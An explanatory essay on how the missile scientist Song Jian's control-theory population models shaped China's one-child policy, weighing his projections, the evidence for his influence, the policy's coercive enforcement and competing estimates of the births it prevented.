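# Song Jian's Population Models and China's One-Child Policy

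## Song Jian's population model and where it came from

China's one-child policy limited births nationally from 1980 to 2015, though some accounts date it from 1979, when officials began promoting the one-child family. On 25 September 1980 the Communist Party's Central Committee published an Open Letter in which it asked members of the Party and its youth league to have only one child. The letter, which Wenxuecity (2024) quotes in Chinese, looked 30 years ahead. Officials answered doubts by saying the policy could change if births fell too far. From the mid-1980s many rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. The government raised the limit to two children in 2015 and three in 2021.

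Births had been falling for a decade before the letter. Gu and Cai (2011) estimate that China's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates, fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978. They credit the "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which urged late marriage, long gaps between births and few children. At the replacement level, about 2.1, a population eventually stops growing or shrinking, migration aside, but this can take half a century. A country with many young people keeps growing after its fertility falls because those young people have yet to become parents, an effect demographers call population momentum. China had 960 million people in 1978, up from 540 million in 1949, and according to *Demographic Implications of Family Size Alternatives in the People's Republic of China*, the government wanted zero growth by 2000.

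Song Jian, born in 1931, was one of China's leading missile scientists. He joined the Communist army at 14, studied in Moscow in the 1950s and came home in 1960 to work on missile guidance. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010), which reprints an item from *Science*, describes him as a specialist in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies) and a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. He began working on population in the late 1970s and ran the State Science and Technology Commission from 1985 to 1998.

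Song's interest grew out of a Western book, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), which presented a computer model of the world built for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the planet's future. *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried, 2011) recounts that the model tracked population, industry, pollution, food and the depletion of resources, and that growth ran into limits within a hundred years if those trends continued. This result was a projection, meaning a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, not a forecast of what will happen.

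### The Dutch source

Song's population work drew on Dutch research, though people disagree about how closely. Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* recounts the story as Geert Jan Olsder remembers it. In the spring of 1975, Olsder was a young mathematician at Twente University of Technology when a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced. Huibert Kwakernaak, the professor who would normally have received them, was away, so Olsder looked after Song for the day. When they ran out of things to say, Olsder took him to the campus bar for a beer and described his group's study of population growth, which asked how to correct the wrong mix of ages on an imagined island with no migration. Song was interested at once. The two met again in Helsinki in 1978, at a congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, but Olsder learned what Song had done with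 the idea only in 2008, when a journalist called him about anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's new book, *Just One Child*.

Greenhalgh emphasizes Helsinki. In her article *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she writes that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" reworked the Club of Rome's ideas in 1978–80. Ridley's popular retelling moves the beer to Helsinki, on what he calls Song's first visit to the West. That cannot be right if Olsder remembers Twente correctly. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, an essay hostile to Greenhalgh, points out that Song's name is missing from the Helsinki proceedings, though he could have sat in the audience. The essay adds that *Blueprint for Survival*, the environmental book Greenhalgh reports Song citing, used no world model and had nothing to do with the Club of Rome.

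Olsder is the best witness, since he was present on both occasions. He was recalling events from decades earlier, but the work he says he described certainly existed in 1975. He also had a real tie to the Club of Rome, since Olsder and Strijbos (1974), in *World Dynamics*, had already applied optimisation to the world model of Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose work *The Limits to Growth* built on. The population study that followed was much narrower and left out pollution, food and industry. If Song took his problem from Twente, it was a problem in control theory (the mathematics of steering a system, such as a missile, by adjusting an input). The essay is probably right that he never built a world model like the one in *The Limits to Growth*.

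In *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, Olsder and Strijbos start from a closed population with a known number of people at each age. The planner controls only the number of births per unit of time and must reach a smaller population, with the same proportions at each age, as quickly as possible. With no other condition, the planner would simply cut births to their final level immediately and wait one full lifespan, until everyone born earlier had died. But a shrinking number of workers would meanwhile have to support a large number of old people. Olsder and Strijbos therefore require people of working age to make up at least a given share of the population at every moment, a constraint that makes the problem hard.

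Their first example is unrealistic, as they admit, but simple enough to follow by hand. Everyone lives exactly one lifespan, the first half of life counts as working age, and workers must be at least a third of the population. The lowest birth rate the planner can reach within two lifespans is one-eighth of the original. Births drop to half the original rate for the first half-lifespan, to a quarter for the second, and to an eighth after that. If people live to 80, each of the first two steps lasts 40 years. Other schedules do equally well, including some in which births rise and fall again and some that pack births into instantaneous bursts, which the stated objective does not penalize. The stepped schedule is the only solution if an extra rule is added that births may never rise.

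The paper leaves out the social and political side of managing a population. Its conclusion mentions a constraint that the two mathematicians had not considered, a minimum level of fertility.

Researchers outside Twente also treated population policy as an optimal control problem, which means choosing an input over time to best meet a stated objective within stated limits. Willekens and Rogers had already reviewed such work in *Normative Modeling in Demo-Economics* (1977), where they list what a problem of this kind needs: an equation for how the system changes, constraints, starting and finishing conditions, and a measure of success. A control theorist of Song's standing could have put these together for population without Olsder's help, so their meeting is better evidence of where Song got the idea than of where he got the technique.

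### Song's equations

Song published the model many times. Kocsis's *Tudomány, modernitás és a kínai egykepolitika megalkotása*, a Hungarian translation of an article by Greenhalgh, lists a quantitative report of 31 January 1980, a paper in an economics journal, and a *People's Daily* article of 7 March on what China's population target should be. For foreign specialists, Song published *Some developments in mathematical demography and their application to the People's Republic of China* in *Theoretical Population Biology* in 1982, and then a book, *Population System Control*, with his colleague Yu Jingyuan. The publisher's description contrasts the book's "methods of systems science" with the approach of demographers. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen reviewed the book for *SIAM Review* in 1990.

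The model has two main equations. Write p(a,t) for the number of people aged a at time t. The first equation describes ageing:

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −μ(a) p

A year from now, the people who are 30 today will be 31, less those who die in between. The left-hand side of the equation follows one group of people as time and age advance together, and μ(a) is the death rate at age a. Wrzaczek, Kuhn and colleagues, in *The Reproductive Value in Distributed Optimal Control Models*, give the same ageing equation, under the name of McKendrick, as the usual starting point in mathematical demography. Song brought from his missile work the habit of asking how to steer a system. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song treated people like missiles, but the programme's paraphrase, that the formulas were identical and only the inputs changed, is too strong.

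The second equation supplies the newborns:

p(0,t) = β(t) ∫ k(a) h(a) p(a,t) da

Here k(a) is the share of people aged a who are women, and h(a) describes how a woman's births are spread over her childbearing years, scaled to add up to one. The integral is therefore a weighted count of women of childbearing age, and multiplying it by the total fertility rate β(t) gives births per year. The planner in the Twente paper sets the number of births directly, whereas the planner in Song's model sets fertility, and births also depend on how many potential mothers earlier decisions have left. Fertility multiplies a quantity that depends on the population it is meant to control, which is why a related Chinese paper, *Bilinear Optimal Control with Constraints in Population Systems*, has "bilinear" in its title. In that paper, fertility is the control variable, the input the controller is assumed able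 to set, and the aim is to bring the population to a desired state.

From these equations Song derived a critical fertility rate. Follow a group of newborns through life. If l(a) is the fraction still alive at age a, the group will have β ∫ k(a) h(a) l(a) da children in all, per member. The population holds steady in the long run when that number is one, so

β_critical = 1 / ∫ k(a) h(a) l(a) da

The population grows without limit above this critical fertility rate and dwindles below it. *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women* gives the value for China as 2.17. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. With 106 boys born for every 100 girls, a woman needs 2.06 children on average to have one daughter. If 95 per cent of daughters survive to become mothers, the figure rises to 2.06/0.95, or 2.17. With 98 per cent survival, it would be 2.10.

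The formula in that paper is correct, but it is the replacement level, which demographers already knew how to calculate, restated in the language of stability theory. The abstract presents the formula as settling decades of guesswork among demographers.

### The projections and the target

In late 1979 Song began giving officials reports on how different fertility rates would affect China's population. His highest and most famous projection was that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080 at a constant three children per woman, a figure repeated in a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Kanebridge News.

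Song also proposed a target population for China. Using assumptions about trends over the next hundred years, his group calculated that the "ideal" population the country could sustain in the long run was 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of the population at the time. On their optimal path to that target, fertility would fall to one child per couple by 1985, stay there for 20 to 40 years and then rise slowly back to replacement level.

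A simplified calculation shows how numbers of this size arise. It treats one billion people as a single generation, replaced every 25 years. At a fertility of 3.0, against a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is 3.0/2.1 = 1.43 times as large as the last. After four generations, or a century, the population is 1.43⁴ billion, or about 4.2 billion. If fertility falls to 2.1 after the first generation, growth stops near 1.4 billion. The table shows results for some fertility paths alongside fuller calculations.

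| Fertility | Toy result | Fuller calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 for a century | 4.2 billion | Song, as reported by Kanebridge News: 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 3.0 for one generation, then 2.1 | 1.4 billion | |
| 2.1 from the start | 1.0 billion | Keyfitz: above 1.5 billion by 2075 |
| 1.0 for one generation, then 2.1 | 0.48 billion | Song's target: 0.65 to 0.7 billion |

The third row shows the effect of population momentum, which the toy model leaves out. *Population and Employment in China* (Keyfitz, 1982) projected China's population with fertility dropping to replacement at once, in 1980. The projected population still reached 1.222 billion in 2000 and passed 1.5 billion by 2075. The extra half-billion comes from momentum, because the generation born in the 1960s was very large. Allowing for momentum would raise the second row from 1.4 billion to around 2 billion. It would also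 raise the last row from 0.48 billion to about 0.7 billion, which makes Song's target consistent with his recommended path.

The close match in the first row is partly luck. Population momentum would raise the toy model's figure, but a gap of 28 years between generations instead of 25 would cut it to about 3.6 billion. Changing lifespans also affect the total, even if fertility stays the same. The size of a steady population equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy, so 20 million births a year sustain 1.3 billion people if they live to 65 and 1.56 billion if they live to 78.

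### Sound arithmetic, weak inputs

Song's arithmetic was correct. A population that averaged three surviving children per couple for a hundred years would roughly quadruple, and leaders who had not heard of population momentum had good reason to learn about it. The problems were in the equations' inputs and the conclusions people drew from the results.

The data were thin. The World Bank's *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* notes that for many years outsiders had little hard information on China's population beyond press reports, eyewitness accounts and scraps of official figures, and that the 1982 census transformed the situation. Keyfitz, writing a few months before that census, treated every statement about China's numbers as provisional. Greenhalgh also complained to Marketplace about the "flimsiness" of Song's evidence. Errors in fertility matter more than errors in the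 starting population, because a 5 per cent error in the starting population is still 5 per cent a century later, while an error in fertility compounds. Replacing the fertility rate of 3.0 in the toy model with the 1978 rate of 2.72 gives a total of 2.8 billion after four generations, a third lower. By the estimates demographers later settled on, the famous projection assumed more children than Chinese women were already having.

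The larger weakness is holding any rate constant for a century. Fertility had more than halved in the eight years to 1978. Holding it at the 1970 level would have implied that the population would multiply almost 59 times in four generations, which is clearly implausible. The 4.26 billion figure was the same kind of projection with a more believable result. Constant rates can also produce a steep decline. *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* (2025), from Peking University's National School of Development, holds the 2023 birth and death rates constant and projects that China's population will fall to around 400 million some time after 2083. The United Nations figure in Scientific American's *China's Population Could Shrink to Half by 2100* is 770 million in 2100. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many children people not yet born will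 have.

Another difficulty is that the model treats the fertility rate β(t) as a control variable that the state can set, when it also depends on parents. Greenhalgh tells Marketplace that many rural families found having only one child "unthinkable", and that Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the plan, made this argument in the key meetings and lost. The bilinear paper does put what its abstract calls "psychological" constraints on fertility. Such constraints can limit what the planner asks for, but they don't describe how couples respond when the planner asks for too much, and that response can alter other terms in the equations. For example, if couples allowed only one child made sure it was a son, and the sex ratio rose to 115 boys born for every 100 girls, the critical fertility rate would rise from 2.17 to about 2.26, because each woman would need to have more children to make up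 for the missing girls. Song's formula includes the sex ratio, but as a constant that the policy does not affect.

Song's group chose its target population before the optimisation began. Optimal control finds the fastest route to whatever target the planner enters, but the target itself comes from outside the mathematics. Willekens and Rogers argued in 1977 that population policy serves ends that are not themselves demographic, and that a trend can be judged good or bad only by its presumed social and economic effects. An "ideal" population is a supply of something divided by an amount per person. In an invented example, a harvest that feeds a billion people at 400 kilograms of grain each would feed 667 million at 600 kilograms. China's 1980 population would be about the right size at the lower ration and 50 per cent too large at the higher one.

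## How far the model caused the policy

Popular accounts often credit Song with the policy. An essay in Law & Liberty says China adopted it "on the recommendation of a weapons scientist". Such accounts usually draw on Greenhalgh. The publisher's summary of her book *Just One Child* says a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking, but her argument has more steps, and some are much better supported than others.

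### Greenhalgh's argument and evidence

Greenhalgh argues that by 1978 China's leaders already wanted slower population growth, and specialists were offering them competing ways to achieve it. Song's group had computers, the prestige of defence science and patrons such as Qian Xuesen. In her account, the group's numbers made one child for nearly every couple look like the only solution, and the leaders adopted the policy for that reason. That last claim could be false even if the others are true, because leaders who had already decided on the policy would also have welcomed the support of a famous scientist with a computer.

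A review of *Just One Child* quotes Greenhalgh's main claim, that the policy came from a new scientific way of thinking inside a government for which "the embrace of science was politically essential to the regime's survival". In *Missile Science, Population Science*, she also counts it as a benefit that "scientific decision-making" broke a political deadlock and let the leaders adopt a strong policy.

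Greenhalgh studied the subject for about twenty years and talked to many insiders. Kocsis's translation of her 2003 article lists ten interviews in its references, seven from 1985–87 and three from 1999, all with unnamed Chinese population specialists. The list of interviews in her book is about ten pages long. She also read the scientists' papers, Party documents and the newspapers. These sources are good evidence of what the specialists believed and how they fought each other, but weaker evidence of what moved Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader. The specialists were recalling events up to twenty years old, and both the winners and the losers had reason to remember Song's numbers as decisive.

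In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) call the record of how the leaders decided "still unclear". Historians have not been able to get the original papers from a June 1978 meeting at which officials may first have discussed a one-child limit.

### Three groups of specialists

Greenhalgh (2008), in *Just one child*, gives a chapter to each of three groups: statisticians, Song's cyberneticists and Marxist humanists.

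Liu Zheng led the statisticians, who saw the problem as a mismatch between population growth and economic growth. With two colleagues he published *Five recommendations for controlling population growth in China* (1980), which blamed population growth of 2 per cent a year since 1949 for unemployment and slow gains in living standards. They wanted political education backed by economic measures, with jobs, food rations, wages and bonuses coordinated with family planning. They also wanted to protect old people's living standards.

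Greenhalgh told Marketplace that Song's group was the hard-line one and wanted a strict, mandatory limit. It also had the means to be heard. Demography and sociology had been "essentially demolished under Mao", she says in the item the UCI School of Social Sciences reprinted, while most defence scientists kept working.

Liang Zhongtang, the best-known critic of the plan, was one of the humanists. He had never been to college and had taught himself demography. In an interview with Marketplace (2010), he says he was the first to warn that one-child families would age the population and leave too few workers. He expected a shortage of soldiers, and families in which one child would have to look after two parents and four grandparents. He also objected that farmers would not stop at one child.

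Liang's alternative was two children, born late and far apart. Spacing slows growth even when it prevents no births in the long run. Suppose the average age at which women give birth rises by four years over two decades. Those 20 years then contain only 16 years' worth of births, a fifth fewer than otherwise, though every woman still has two children. Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, describes a study by Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts from soon after the policy began. It found that a two-child limit with a minimum marriage age of 25 would have met the official goal of staying under 1.2 billion people in 2000. Keyfitz's projection supports this finding, since it came close to 1.2 billion without any extra spacing.

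All three groups argued for limiting births, so the leaders would have heard that case whichever one they listened to. The specialists disagreed about how many children to allow and how much pressure to apply.

### From Chengdu to the Open Letter

The groups met at a population conference in Chengdu in December 1979. Liang remembers that Song could calculate a hundred years of population figures within an hour, at a time when hardly anyone in China had a computer. The demonstration absorbed the director of the State Council's family planning office, and Liang immediately concluded that the leaders would accept Song's methods.

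The computer added speed and prestige, but little that someone couldn't have worked out by hand. It could also have helped Liang, because Song's equations track every age group and so could have shown the ageing that Liang warned about. The Twente mathematicians had made the share of workers their central constraint. Song's group had set its target as a total number of people, which didn't specify how many of them would be old.

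After Chengdu, Song's work quickly reached senior leaders. Between his group's January report and its March article in the *People's Daily*, the state news agency Xinhua carried the group's projections. Two vice premiers, Chen Muhua and Wang Zhen, endorsed the work. The Party's Secretariat then had its staff hold five meetings on population.

The economist Tian Xueyuan drafted the report of those meetings. In *我国全面实施二孩政策* (2015), a Chinese newspaper article on the end of the policy, he recalls that 63 people formally attended, including senior officials, natural scientists and social scientists. He says they agreed to promote one child per couple, discussed at length the problems this might cause, and meant to restrict one generation's births, for about 25 years and at most 30. Tian had signed the March article with Song, so he is not a neutral witness. Thirty years falls within the 20 to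 40 years of one-child families on Song's optimal path, but Tian derives the limit from the length of a generation, so the match is weak evidence that the limit came from Song's model.

The Open Letter followed on 25 September. According to White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*, the letter argued that the Party had waited two decades too long and that population momentum could now carry the total to 1.5 billion by 2000. That figure is about a third of Song's most famous number, and Liu's statisticians could have made the same case.

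### The order of events

Dates are the main problem for the claim that Song's model gave the leaders the idea.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 1978 | Premier Hua Guofeng sets a goal of cutting population growth below 1 per cent a year within three years |
| October 1978 | The Central Committee approves a report recommending one child per couple, two at most |
| June 1979 | Chen Yun, a senior Party leader, says the rule should be one only |
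| August 1979 | Chen Muhua argues for planned control of population growth in the *People's Daily* |
| October 1979 | Deng tells British visitors that China encourages one child per couple and rewards those who promise it |
| December 1979 | Song demonstrates his projections at Chengdu |
| January–March 1980 | Song's group publishes its report and its *People's Daily* article |
| September 1980 | Open Letter |

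Yi Fuxian, a long-standing opponent of the policy, writes in the Taipei Times that Chen Muhua, who ran the government's birth-planning group, first proposed the one-child rule in 1979. He says Chen Yun and Deng backed her because they wrongly feared grain shortages. Enforcement was also tightening. Health ministry figures cited by Whyte, Wang and Cai show that birth-control operations rose from 21.7 million in 1978 to 30.6 million in 1979. Nearly all of them took place before anyone at Chengdu saw Song's computer work.

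Demographers who know the Chinese sources mostly accept the argument from timing. In Brookings' *Population, Policy, and Politics*, Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang ask why China alone chose so extreme a measure, and conclude that the idea came from Party leaders and that scientists supplied evidence for it. Liang, who published a history of the policy in 2014, has also said that Greenhalgh overstates the influence of Song's group. His opinion carries some weight because he lost the argument to Song and might have been glad to blame him.

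White partly takes the other side. She writes that in 1979 a group of top scientists announced that China needed a one-child limit and persuaded Deng that it was absolutely necessary. But Deng was promoting one-child families by October of that year. *Population Governance in the PRC* (Jacka 2007) also describes White's book on the subject as treating the limit as the logical outcome of an idea Mao voiced in 1957, that the state should plan births as it plans production. If the policy did grow out of that idea, the scientists would have had little persuading to do.

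Jacka thinks White exaggerates how united the leaders were, and cites the demographer Thomas Scharping, who found many years of controversy among them. This matters because Greenhalgh's case depends on the leaders having been deadlocked until an outsider intervened. Two rising leaders, Zhao Ziyang and Hu Yaobang, did doubt in 1980 that the plan was workable. The 1978 document, which promoted one child but tolerated two, was also milder than a limit of one child for nearly every couple. Yi credits Chen Muhua with the proposal, but still says the leaders decided to carry it out only after Song and Tian warned them of a population of 4.26 billion.

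### The Western connection

*Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, particularly the Club of Rome. *Ending an Era of Population Control in China* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) goes further and calls the policy a "blind imitation of Western population science".

In *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, Ugo Bardi reports checking the proceedings of the 1978 Helsinki congress, where Greenhalgh says Song encountered the Club of Rome's ideas. He found 294 papers, none devoted to population growth, and no member of the Club among the listed speakers. The people who originally wrote *The Limits to Growth* told him they hadn't known the congress took place. Bardi thanks two of them at the end of the essay, so he is not a disinterested source, but anyone can check the proceedings.

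The link to control theory has better support. Greenhalgh's reference list includes a 1977 chapter by Kwakernaak, the Twente professor who was away when Song visited, on applying control theory to population policy. But influence from Dutch engineers would not show that Song drew on the Club of Rome, and neither influence can explain why China had been setting birth targets since the early 1970s.

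Bardi's objection barely weakens the rest of Greenhalgh's argument. He accepts that Song probably picked up the West's general worry about overpopulation while in Europe. In his account, the Chinese government acted after Song extrapolated the population trend, which gives Song more influence than Wang, Cai and Gu do.

### Originating, hardening or justifying the policy

People who say the model "caused" the policy may mean that it gave leaders the idea, that it made the policy stricter or brought it about sooner, or that it justified what they had already chosen.

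The evidence is strongest that Song's projections helped justify the policy. Whyte, Wang and Cai say the projections offered a "scientific-sounding justification" for a policy that leaders had been considering since 1978. The order of events fits this account, but fits very badly with the claim that Song gave leaders the idea.

It is harder to tell whether Song made the policy stricter or sped it up. A good justification can change the outcome when some leaders have doubts, and Liang's memory of the official at Chengdu suggests that the numbers impressed influential people. If Song's group did change the outcome, its effect in the early years was probably that the government demanded one child from nearly everyone instead of pressing hard for one while tolerating a second. The strict version lasted only until 1984, when the government made an exception for rural couples with a daughter. Without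 Song's work on population, China might well have begun with something like that milder rule. Nobody can say how many families would have been spared coercion, because officials were already using it in the 1970s.

Olsder thinks the policy would have come anyway. He has no special knowledge of what China's leaders were thinking, and he may not want to believe that a conversation he had over a beer led to the policy. But the dates support the narrower claim that China would have had some kind of one-child campaign anyway.

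Song may have had more influence later. Yi reports that after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Song persuaded Jiang Zemin, the new Party leader, to tighten the policy, and that fertility fell below replacement level within two years. Yi gives no source for the conversation. Whyte, Wang and Cai confirm that enforcement became stricter around then, as local Party secretaries became responsible for meeting birth targets, but they attribute most of the decline in fertility since 1980 to economic growth. If Yi is right, Song was by then a State Councillor, one of the government's most senior officials, and could press his views without a model.

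### What the engineers decided

Technocratic overreach means using specialists' formal methods to settle a question that depends on values, or on facts the methods cannot supply. Whether this happened with the one-child policy depends on who made which decisions.

Deng's government set a goal of $1,000 in national output per head by 2000, and later cut it to $800. According to White, the scientists worked back from this goal to a population ceiling of 1.2 billion, and from that ceiling to a limit of one child per couple.

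The ceiling of 1.2 billion people was based less on calculation than it appeared. An economy producing $1.2 trillion gives 1.2 billion people $1,000 each, or 1.5 billion people $800 each. By this crude arithmetic, which ignores what the extra people would produce, cutting the goal from $1,000 to $800 per person left room for another 300 million, yet the ceiling stayed the same. If the leaders cut the goal because they expected a smaller economy, there was no extra room, but then the ceiling depended on a guess about economic growth that a population model could not provide.

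The step from the ceiling to a one-child limit was weaker still, since a two-child limit with later marriage would also have kept the population under the ceiling. The other target, 650 to 700 million people in about a century, ruled out two children, and it came from Song's group. Choosing that target meant deciding how much parents at the time should give up so that people in 2080 could live in a less populous country. Song's group overreached by presenting this decision as a scientific result, and the leaders who used the result to end the argument with Liang share the blame.

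Politicians, not the engineers, decided other parts of the policy. Song's equations include a fertility rate but no method for lowering it. Politicians exempted ethnic minorities from the one-child limit and let local officials coerce women into abortions. They also chose to announce the policy in a letter instead of a law, which Yi attributes to scepticism among senior leaders. White writes that they relaxed the rule in 1984 because of rural resistance, reports of infanticide and conflict among top leaders over the direction of reform.

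## What the policy did to families and to births

Local officials enforced the one-child limit with a system they already had. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai describe how birth-planning workers in the 1970s recorded each woman's births, contraception and even menstrual cycles to catch unapproved pregnancies early. A woman who became pregnant without permission faced constant pressure to have an abortion. At one site in rural Guangdong in 1979–80, officials held dozens of pregnant women at the brigade headquarters for days or weeks while urging them to consent to abortions.

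### Permits, fines and operations

Couples had to get a permit before having a child, which *The Astonishing Population Averted by China’s Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) compares to getting a driving licence. In the early 1980s officials pressed women to have an intrauterine device (IUD) fitted after a first birth, couples to have one partner sterilized after a second, and women to abort a third pregnancy. *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) lists the usual penalties for an extra child: parents could lose 10 to 20 per cent of their wages for 3 to 14 years, and public schools could turn the child away. Families who stopped at one received a child allowance and easier access to housing, schools and jobs.

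A central decree in 1991 made enforcement harsher. In many provinces fines rose to two or three times average annual pay, and families typically paid them off over 7 or 14 years. Under the "one-vote veto" rule, an official who missed the local birth target could lose a promotion or even his post, however well the local economy was doing. This gave officials a strong career reason to force abortions.

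Some parents hid their extra children or gave them to other families to raise. The 1991 decree encouraged equally heavy penalties for the adopters, and some parents then abandoned children, mostly daughters. Foreign families later adopted 120,000 children from state orphanages. Abuses continued into the policy's last years. *One Year Later, Initial Impact of China’s Population Planning Policy*, by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, lists forced sterilization, coerced IUD insertion, four forced abortions in Xinjiang, and a case in which the authorities refused to register a child because the mother did not want an IUD.

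### The campaigns of 1983 and 1991

Qian Xinzhong, a former health minister, ran the national family planning commission from May 1982 to December 1983 and pushed the rule that called for an IUD after the first birth and sterilization after the second. Health ministry figures for 1983 show 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilizations (about four-fifths of them on women) and 17.8 million IUD insertions. There were 2.7 times as many abortions as in 1978. The United Nations gave its 1983 population award jointly to Qian and Indira Gandhi.

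The ministry's totals include both voluntary and forced procedures, so they don't show how many were forced. The sudden peak is still good evidence of coercion, because the number of people who want sterilization does not normally surge in one year and then drop back.

The evidence is thinner for the 1991 campaign in Shandong province, known as the "Hundred Childless Days". Yi Fuxian writes in the Taipei Times that officials rounded up women and forced them to have abortions or induced labour, and that Peng Peiyun, then head of the family planning commission, praised the campaign and urged other places to copy it. He gives no count of procedures for Shandong. He reports that the province had only 40 per cent as many six-year-olds as ten-year-olds in 2000, but those six-year-olds were born around 1994, so the figure reflects several years of enforcement and probably some hidden children too.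 National figures show a jump in birth-control operations in 1991. For Peng's whole tenure, from 1988 to 1998, Yi gives totals of 110 million IUD insertions, 41 million sterilizations and 110 million abortions. He calls these "often coerced", so the totals include voluntary procedures.

### The rural exception and fertility after 1980

The 1984 exception allowed rural couples whose first child was a girl to have a second, usually after a wait of four to six years. By the end of 1989 this was the rule in 18 provinces. Since about half of first children are girls, it allowed an average of roughly 1.5 children per couple. Jiangsu and Sichuan, two very populous provinces, limited nearly all their villagers to one child. If everyone had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, nearly two-thirds of the population would have had only one child.

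Fertility had more than halved in the 1970s, and at first the new policy did not lower it much further. It dipped in 1980, rebounded, and stayed above two children per woman until about 1990. One reason is that officials stopped enforcing the late marriage ages of the 1970s. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which brought many births forward. Another reason is that the communes, which had made families easier to monitor, were broken up. In a 1982 directive quoted in *Why Xi’s Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing* (Thornton, 2026), officials complained that farmers now wanted more children, especially boys, to provide labour and to qualify for more land.

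The lasting drop in births came in the 1990s, after the one-vote veto and the larger fines. China's economy was also growing very fast by then, and demographers still argue about whether enforcement or economic growth mattered more.

### How many births the policy prevented

Chinese officials say that birth limits prevented 400 million births. The number goes back to a study for the family planning commission in the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. That line implied 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998, compared with 15.6 in China's official statistics. Adding up the gap for every year since 1970 gave 338 million births.

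Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) trace the later history of the official estimate of births averted in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*. In 2006 the minister in charge raised the estimate to 400 million by the end of 2005. By 2009 officials were using the same figure for the period since 1980, even though that period excludes the 1970s, when fertility fell most.

Whyte, Wang and Cai replaced the straight line with the average of 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 were close to China's, including Brazil, South Korea and Thailand. None had mandatory birth control, yet their average rate fell to 22.0 per 1,000 by 1998. This comparison alone removes half of the 1998 gap. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen further than their average even without mandatory birth control.

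Goodkind used the same 16 countries to defend a very large estimate of the policy's effect. He started with China's population in 1970, applied the other countries' fertility year by year, and compared the result with China's real population. He estimated that China had 520 million fewer people in 2015 because of its birth limits. When he used only Vietnam, which he considers the best single match, the figure was 360 million. Both figures count missing people rather than births, and they include the would-be children of people who were never born. The table gives the fertility rates he used, with Vietnam's shifted by a few years so that it starts at the same rate as China.

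| Year | China | Vietnam | 16 countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 1980 | 2.24 | 4.13 | 4.60 |
| 1990 | 2.21 | 2.84 | 3.40 |
| 2000 | 1.56 | 2.12 | 2.34 |
| 2010 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Goodkind credits about 120 million of the 520 million to the campaign of the 1970s and the other 400 million to the one-child policy. This split assumes that without the policy, fertility would have followed the last column from 1980 on. Wang and colleagues point out that fertility would then have had to jump from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. Some rebound was likely once the communes broke up, but a rise of nearly two children per woman within a year is not believable. They also object that the realistic alternative to the policy was a looser limit, not an end to birth control.

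Goodkind is more convincing on the 1990s. Chinese fertility fell to 1.5 when income per head was about $2,900, while Taiwan's fell that low only after its income had passed $27,000. Vietnam had a two-child limit, but its fines were a few months' income, compared with years of income in China, and Vietnamese fertility levelled off at around two. He concludes that without harsh enforcement Chinese mothers would have had half a child more on average. Wang and colleagues reply that China's fertility closely tracked that of Thailand, which had no compulsory limits, and that by 2015 China was three times as rich as Vietnam. But when Thailand's fertility reached 1.5, its income was more than three times what China's had been at the same point, so this comparison partly supports Goodkind.

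His figure of half a child per woman implies a total much smaller than 400 million. With about 17 million births a year and a fertility rate of 1.6, an extra half a child per woman would have meant some 5 million more births a year, or about 130 million over 25 years. Much of the rest of his total depends on the high fertility he assumes for the 1980s.

Gietel-Basten and colleagues found that the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect on fertility. They compared China with a "synthetic China", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match China's fertility, schooling, income and other features before each policy began. They estimated that the 1970s campaign had reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of that decade, but after 1979 real and synthetic fertility were too close to tell apart statistically.

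That second comparison is weak. South Korea makes up 75 per cent of the mix, and the mix was about 2.7 times as rich as China in the 1970s. South Korea then grew quickly and had its own strong family planning programme, so its fertility is a poor guide to what Chinese villagers would have done. Gietel-Basten also co-wrote the reply to Goodkind, so the two papers aren't independent. Roughly 100 million births, the figure Goodkind attributes to his critics, seems easier to defend than zero or 400 million.

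### The two-child county

From 1985 the government let Yicheng, a farming county in Shanxi province, try roughly what Liang Zhongtang had proposed for the whole country. Almost every couple there could have two children, but under strict conditions. As Xu (2013) explains in *Two-child study quells fears of a baby boom*, women could not marry before 23 or men before 25, and a woman had to wait until 24 for her first child and 30 for her second. An IUD was compulsory after the first birth and sterilization after the second.

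Local officials worried that villagers would then demand a third or fourth child. But the county's population grew by only 22.8 per cent between 1982 and 2010, compared with 29.8 per cent nationally and 41.2 per cent in Shanxi, according to China Daily (2013). The county's statistics bureau counted 104 boys for every 100 girls, compared with about 118 nationally, China Daily (2012) reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese county reins in birth-rate* reports a claim that the same rule nationwide would have kept China's population under 1.2 billion.

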